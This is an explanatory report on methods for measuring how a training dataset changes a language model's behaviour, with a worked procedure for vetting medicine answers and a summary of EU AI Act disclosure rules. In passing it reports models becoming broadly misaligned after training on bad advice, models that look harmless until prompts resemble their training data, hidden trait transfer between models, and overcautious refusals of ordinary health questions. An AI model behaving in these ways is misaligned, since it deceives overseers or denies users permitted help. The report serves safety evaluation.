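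A result on artificial sequences may not apply to language, so Wang and colleagues set conditions for extending a claim from one to the other. The predicted effect must appear in the artificial setting (internal validity), and an effect in the same direction must appear in a matched real setting (external validity). If only the first condition is met, the claim holds only for the artificial data. The researcher must also state in advance which result would count as a failure.

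In one example, a small GPT-2 model was trained on the output of a Markov chain, a process in which each token depends only on the one before. The chain produced about 1 bit of new information per token, as much as a coin toss. The trained model then generated text at different temperatures (temperature controls how varied a model's choices are). Text counted as typical if its surprise under the original chain was between 0.8 and 1.2 bits per token.

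| How the model chose each token | Surprise per token | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable | 0.694 | Too predictable |
| Temperature 1 | 0.866 | Typical |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.979 | Typical |
| Temperature 1.5 | 1.406 | Too unlikely |

For the real setting, they looked at text from the ordinary GPT-2 model and saw a similar change, from repetitive sentences to rambling ones. They label this check "Qualitative only" and do not claim to have shown transfer, so the example does not yet satisfy their own rule. The check also kept the training data fixed and changed only how the model generated text, so it provides no evidence about a dataset's effect.

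Wang and colleagues acknowledge the objection that artificial sequences leave out meaning, context and style. This is a serious problem for safety, because it is hard to see how a Markov chain could represent flattery or deception. The method seems more promising for general questions, such as how much repetition a model can tolerate or whether a filter removes too much variety.

### Testing what the trained model does

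The most direct method is to train the model with and without the dataset and compare what the two versions do. A developer who worries that a dataset will make a model help with fraud can ask both versions for help with fraud, and does not have to infer their behaviour from loss, gradients or activations. The extra training runs are often feasible for fine-tuning data.

Behavioural scores, like probe scores, vary between training runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that on most tasks, the scores of their largest models could have a standard deviation of up to two percentage points across reruns. A two-point gap between datasets may therefore be due to chance, even with three runs per dataset.

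A test can also measure the wrong thing. Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues note that training data may contain benchmark questions, and that a benchmark may not match the field in which people will use the model. Such contamination is a particular problem when measuring a dataset's effect, because a new dataset that includes the test questions will raise the score and look valuable. A developer should therefore search each new dataset for the test questions before comparing scores.

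Goodhart's law applies to behavioural tests as well as probes. If a developer repeatedly chooses data that raise a test's score, the model may learn the test's format or a shortcut, such as picking the longest answer, without getting better at what the test is meant to measure.

For safety, the greatest risk is probably that the tests are too narrow. Matlin and colleagues describe a benchmark score as a sample of one facet of an ability. Dubiński and colleagues' models, for example, seemed harmless until the questions resembled the training data. Comparing open-ended answers from the two models can reveal changes that a fixed list of questions would miss, though someone still has to choose the prompts.

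### The methods compared

The table includes probing tests and the screening of examples by their activations, for comparison.

| Method | Cost | Training needed first | Unforeseen effects | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy runs | About 2% of the full run for each dataset at 150 million parameters, less with better metrics | Small models, one for each dataset | Only those that appear in small models and that the tests cover | Rankings can change with learning rate, repetition and model size |
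| Influence functions | Gradients for every document searched | A model trained on the data | Can point to unexpected documents, but only for a chosen behaviour | Miss documents when many teach the same thing |
| Datamodels | Many runs on subsets, or gradients from fewer models | Models trained on parts of the data | Only in the outputs they predict | Linear ones ignore interactions, and predictions are weak |
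| Synthetic data probes | Low | A small model trained on artificial sequences | Unlikely, since the researcher chooses what to vary | Results may not apply to real text |
| Behavioural evaluation | Low for the tests, high for training both models | The full model, with and without the dataset | Yes, if the prompts are varied enough | Contamination, shortcuts and narrow tests |
| Probing tests | Low once both models exist | Models with and without the dataset | Only in properties with a probe | A score can change without any change in behaviour |
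| Screening by activations | Half an hour on one GPU for 10,000 examples | None beyond the existing model | No, because it needs a chosen behaviour | Successful forecasts cover very few behaviours |

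## A procedure for deciding whether to use a dataset

None of these methods is good enough on its own to settle whether to use a dataset, but a developer can combine them, using the cheap ones to choose which training runs to pay for. Nobody seems to have tested such a combination as a whole. The approach suits fine-tuning data best, because a developer can usually afford to repeat fine-tuning runs. In a hypothetical example, a company wants to add 10,000 answers about medicines to the fine-tuning data for a health assistant.

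### State the decision and the harm that would reverse it

The company should write down what it is deciding, what it hopes to gain, and how much harm would change its mind. For example, it might add the answers unless they raise the share of harmful requests the assistant complies with by two percentage points or more. Without a limit set in advance, a team that has already paid for the data can explain away almost any bad result. The measurement is a waste of money if no possible result would change the decision.

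In their proposal for studying artificial sequences, Wang and colleagues keep a record that a developer could copy. For each claim, they write down what they changed, what stayed the same, which direction they expect the result to go, what result would make them reject the claim, and whether they have checked it.

The company also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose each model answers 1,000 harmful requests, and compliance is 5.0% without the new data and 5.5% with it. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 2.5, so the true increase could still exceed the two-point limit. Under a cautious rule, the company would accept the dataset only if the whole interval were below that limit. If the rates stayed the same, this would require about 1,700 requests per model, or more once the company allows for differences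 between training runs.

### Fix the model and the mixture

A dataset's effect can reverse in another mixture or model, so the company should test the answers in the mixture and base model it plans to use. It should also decide whether the new answers will lengthen training or replace other data.

The company should test both models after any further training they will receive, because fine-tuning can expose differences that were invisible right after safety training, as it did in the *Safety Pretraining* experiments. If customers will fine-tune the assistant themselves, the company should run some ordinary fine-tuning on both models before comparing them.

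### List the intended and feared effects

The intended effect here is more accurate answers about medicines. The feared effects are that the assistant will tell people how to poison someone, or that it will refuse ordinary questions about doses. If some answers in the dataset are subtly wrong, the assistant may also become misaligned on unrelated subjects, as GPT-4o did after training on bad advice.

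The company can add to this list by asking a language model to predict side effects, and by including general behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. It should also check whether a model wrote any of the answers and, if so, which one, since traits can pass between models through text that looks harmless.

The next step is to pick a few effects that could reverse the decision and set a limit for each. The remaining tests are exploratory, and a surprising result in one is a reason to run another test.

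### Train with and without the data

The company trains several models with the new answers and several without, changing only the seed within each group. Five runs in each group would cost about $180,000 at the estimated price of a fine-tuning run for the larger Olmo 3 model, and less with a smaller model.

Where two datasets may interact, the company needs a two-by-two design, with models trained on both datasets, on each one alone and on neither. Datasets that teach similar behaviour are obvious candidates. For example, a developer might want to drop two sets of refusals to save training time, with these invented results:

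| Refusal data in the mixture | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Both datasets | 3% |
| Only the first | 4% |
| Only the second | 4% |
| Neither | 15% |

Dropping either dataset raises compliance by one point, but dropping both raises it by 12. Separate tests would have made both look unnecessary.

Interactions are harder to measure than ordinary effects because the calculation combines four averages instead of two, each with its own error. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, five runs per mixture give a standard error of 0.63 points for an ordinary effect and 0.89 for an interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the ordinary effect would take 40 runs in total, compared with 10 for the ordinary effect. A developer should therefore use this design only for pairs where an interaction could change the decision.

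### Retrain the probes and check them

If the company uses probes, it should train new ones on every model and run a control task alongside each, to see how much of a change comes from the probe itself. The test set should include examples where the likely cue doesn't match the property, such as harmless questions that contain the word "overdose".

A small pilot can show whether a probe is worth pursuing. When two models' scores differ by only about half a percentage point, Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting the pilot data into six parts and running the comparison six times, with a different part as the test set each time. If the two models still score almost the same, the company can drop that probe. The six results share most of their training examples, so they are less independent than results from six new samples would be.

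### Correct for the number of tests

In 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, a dataset that has no effect still has a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A correction such as Holm-Bonferroni reduces that risk but also makes real harm harder to detect, so it suits claims of benefit better than claims of safety. For the few harms that could reverse the decision, the company should rely on the limits and intervals it chose at the start.

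### Confirm the result on behaviour

The company should then compare the models' answers. Some prompts should resemble the new data in format and subject, because misalignment can go unnoticed without such prompts. Raters should not know which model wrote each answer.

If behaviour gets worse while the probe scores stay the same, the company should trust the behaviour. If a probe score changes while behaviour does not, the company should look for prompts where the change might matter, but the score alone is a poor reason to reject the data.

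### Repeat the test on another model

If the company will train only one model on the answers, only the test on that model matters. Repeating the tests on another model matters when the first tests used a smaller model, or when the company wants to apply its decision to a later model. Sahak and colleagues found that even two models with nearly the same design can respond differently to the same data.

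Each step has a typical way of failing that the company can watch for.

| Step | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| State the decision | The limit changes after the results arrive |
| Fix the model and the mixture | Someone changes the proportions or the base model after the test |
| List the effects | Every test is about the dataset's own subject |
| Train with and without the data | Runs on the same data differ as much as the two groups do |
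| Retrain the probes | The control score changes as much as the real one |
| Correct for the number of tests | The verdict rests on one surprising result that nobody has repeated |
| Confirm on behaviour | The prompts are all from a standard test that both models pass easily |
| Repeat on another model | The effect changes direction |

### Three uses of a probe result

How good a probe has to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. When a developer uses it only to suggest what to test, a mistake leads to one unnecessary test, so weak evidence is enough. The score only has to change by more than it does between reruns. Even a probe that detects the wrong cue can be useful here, since a developer who looks into the change may identify the cue.

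Using a probe to rank datasets for expensive tests requires more evidence, because the developer may never test the lowest-ranked ones. The developer needs to know how often the ranking has missed harmful datasets, measured on datasets not used to build the probe. The DataShield experiments come closest to providing this, but they covered only compliance with harmful requests and ranked examples within a dataset, not whole datasets.

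To accept or reject a dataset on a probe's score alone, a developer would need evidence that changes in the score predict changes in behaviour across many datasets, in similar models and data mixtures. The error rate would also have to be low enough for the harm in question. No published probe appears to meet this standard for a safety property. A developer might still rely on the score alone when a mistake would do little damage and be easy to undo, such as when choosing between two sets of film reviews for an experiment.

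### A worked example of screening

Suppose a developer has 40 candidate datasets, 5 of them harmful. A screen based on probes catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it flags 7.5 datasets, 4 harmful and 3.5 harmless, and misses 1 harmful one.

Only 53% of the flagged datasets are harmful, so a developer who rejected them all would discard nearly as many harmless datasets as harmful ones. About 3% of the 32.5 datasets that pass the screen are harmful, compared with 12.5% of the original 40. The screen is therefore much more useful for choosing which datasets to test than for deciding which to use.

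Whether to use the screen depends on how much damage a miss would do, where a miss means using one harmful dataset. The table gives the total expected loss from each plan, counting the resources needed to fully test one dataset as 1. We assume that the full test is always right and that the screen takes almost no resources.

| Plan | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
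| Use all 40 without testing | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Screen, then test only the flagged datasets | 8.5 | 17.5 | 107.5 |
| Test all 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If a miss costs less than about 1.9 times as much as a test, testing isn't worth the money. Between 1.9 and 32.5 times, the screen is the cheapest plan, and above 32.5 the developer should test everything. Testing a dataset takes five fine-tuning runs at $18,000 each, or $90,000, and all the candidates can share one set of comparison runs that leave out the new data. At that price, the upper threshold is about $2.9 million. The harm from an assistant that flatters its users a little more may cost less than that, but the harm from one that helps someone make a weapon could cost far more.

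The developer can also make the screen stricter by lowering its threshold. Suppose the lower threshold catches 96% of the harmful datasets but wrongly flags 40% of the rest. The developer then tests 18.8 datasets and misses 0.2 harmful ones, on average. If one miss is as bad as running 50 tests, the total burden is equivalent to 28.8 tests, compared with 57.5 for the original screen and 40 for testing everything.

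These calculations require the screen's error rates, which are difficult to know. If the 80% came from catching four of five known harmful datasets, its 95% confidence interval would run from 28% to over 99%. Catching 40 of 50 would narrow the interval to between 66% and 90%, but few developers have 50 known harmful datasets.

Testing a random sample of the datasets that pass the screen can reveal that the screen is bad, but it won't reliably find a good screen's occasional mistake. If one harmful dataset has passed, a sample of ten has only about a 30% chance of including it. But if the screen detects only one harmful dataset in five, so that four have passed, the sample has about a 75% chance of including at least one.

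The example also treats each dataset separately. Datasets that pass alone may still interact, so the developer should test the final mixture too.

### When full tests cost too much

A serious objection is that developers of the largest models cannot afford this procedure for pretraining data. At the estimated price of training Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, five runs with a dataset and five without would cost about $27.5 million. The largest commercial models cost much more to train.

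Screening and small proxy runs can make testing many datasets more manageable. If a proxy run uses 2% of the compute of a full run, trying 40 datasets once each takes less compute than training the full model once. The developer can then use more compute to test the few that look doubtful. The developer can also test several datasets as one group and separate them only if the group does harm, though a harmless result may mean that one dataset is masking the effect of another.

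Testing a dataset on a small model works better for general ability than for safety. A small model may be unable to show the behaviour that the developer fears, in which case its absence is almost no evidence that the dataset is safe. The developer could instead train two copies of a nearly finished large model a little further, one with the dataset and one without. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, documents about well-behaved AI worked almost as well when the model saw them only at the end. But nobody knows whether this is true of harmful data, and the test would miss any effect that depends on seeing the data early.

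If a developer still can't run an adequate test, it makes sense to leave out a dataset that could plausibly cause irreversible harm, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's parameters. If any plausible harm would be easy to notice and repair, the developer can add the dataset late in training and save a copy of the model just before, so that removing the data doesn't require retraining from scratch.

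### What to write down

A later team can reuse a verdict only if it knows how the developer reached it. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection and suitable uses. In 2022, Pushkarna and colleagues proposed principles for Data Cards, which are similar documents made of separate modules. Sahak and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one module could cover a dataset's effects, including spill-over and interactions as well as the intended effect. They called for the AI community to do this jointly, since one team can test only a few models and mixtures.

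They did not design the module, but for the invented health assistant it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 answers about medicines, written by pharmacists, with no text from other models |
| Decision | Add unless compliance with harmful requests rises by 2 points or more |
| Model and mixture | Named base model, with 200,000 general instructions; the new data made training 5% longer |
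| Runs | Five with the data and five without |
| Intended effect | Accuracy on questions about medicines rose by 6 points (95% interval 4 to 8) |
| Side effects | Compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.3 points (−0.8 to 1.4); refusals of ordinary health questions rose by 3 points (1 to 5) |
| Interactions | Not tested |
| Other gaps | Only English, only short conversations |
| Verdict | Add, and test again if the base model or the mixture changes |

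Without entries for untested effects, a reader may assume that the data are safe. Developers should also keep records of the datasets they rejected and the tests that found no effect. If they keep only the striking results, later teams will overestimate how often datasets have large effects.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists what the summary must contain. The obligation began on 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market before then, providers have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

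The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must name each large public dataset they used. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images, used in training. Providers must also list the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content, generally the top 10%. If other AI models wrote some of the training data, providers must name any of those models that are general-purpose and on the market. Those names could help someone who worries about traits passing from one model to another.

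Other entries are too vague to help reconstruct a training set. For text, the provider ticks one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The provider can also keep the exact mixture secret. Slides from the AI Office (2025) on an earlier draft described the aim as disclosing "the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

The template also includes a question about how the provider removed illegal content, but it excludes data selection for other purposes, such as making a model more capable. A filter for legal virology papers therefore seems to fall outside the question. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part, which might reveal such a filter.

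The template has no field for how the data affected the model. The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, although it also hopes that researchers will use it to study risks. A provider could voluntarily report measured effects in the space for additional comments. Without those measurements, a company choosing a model can use the summary to decide what to test, but not to conclude that the model is safe.

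*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that only four of the required summaries had been published by 20 January 2026, with none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It scored those four on up to 242 points of detail, along with a similar Microsoft document that was not presented as a required summary. The summary for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, scored 93% for transparency, compared with 33% for Microsoft's document. A small public project could therefore meet the requirement, so it is harder for large companies to argue that the work is too much for them.

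The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 went to companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks about compliance. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead gives that figure as the total number of companies that received requests, including those about safety. According to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), the Commission has also consulted on further duties for AI developers, including record keeping and independent audits. Those proposals concern copyright, so they too would leave developers to measure the effects of datasets.
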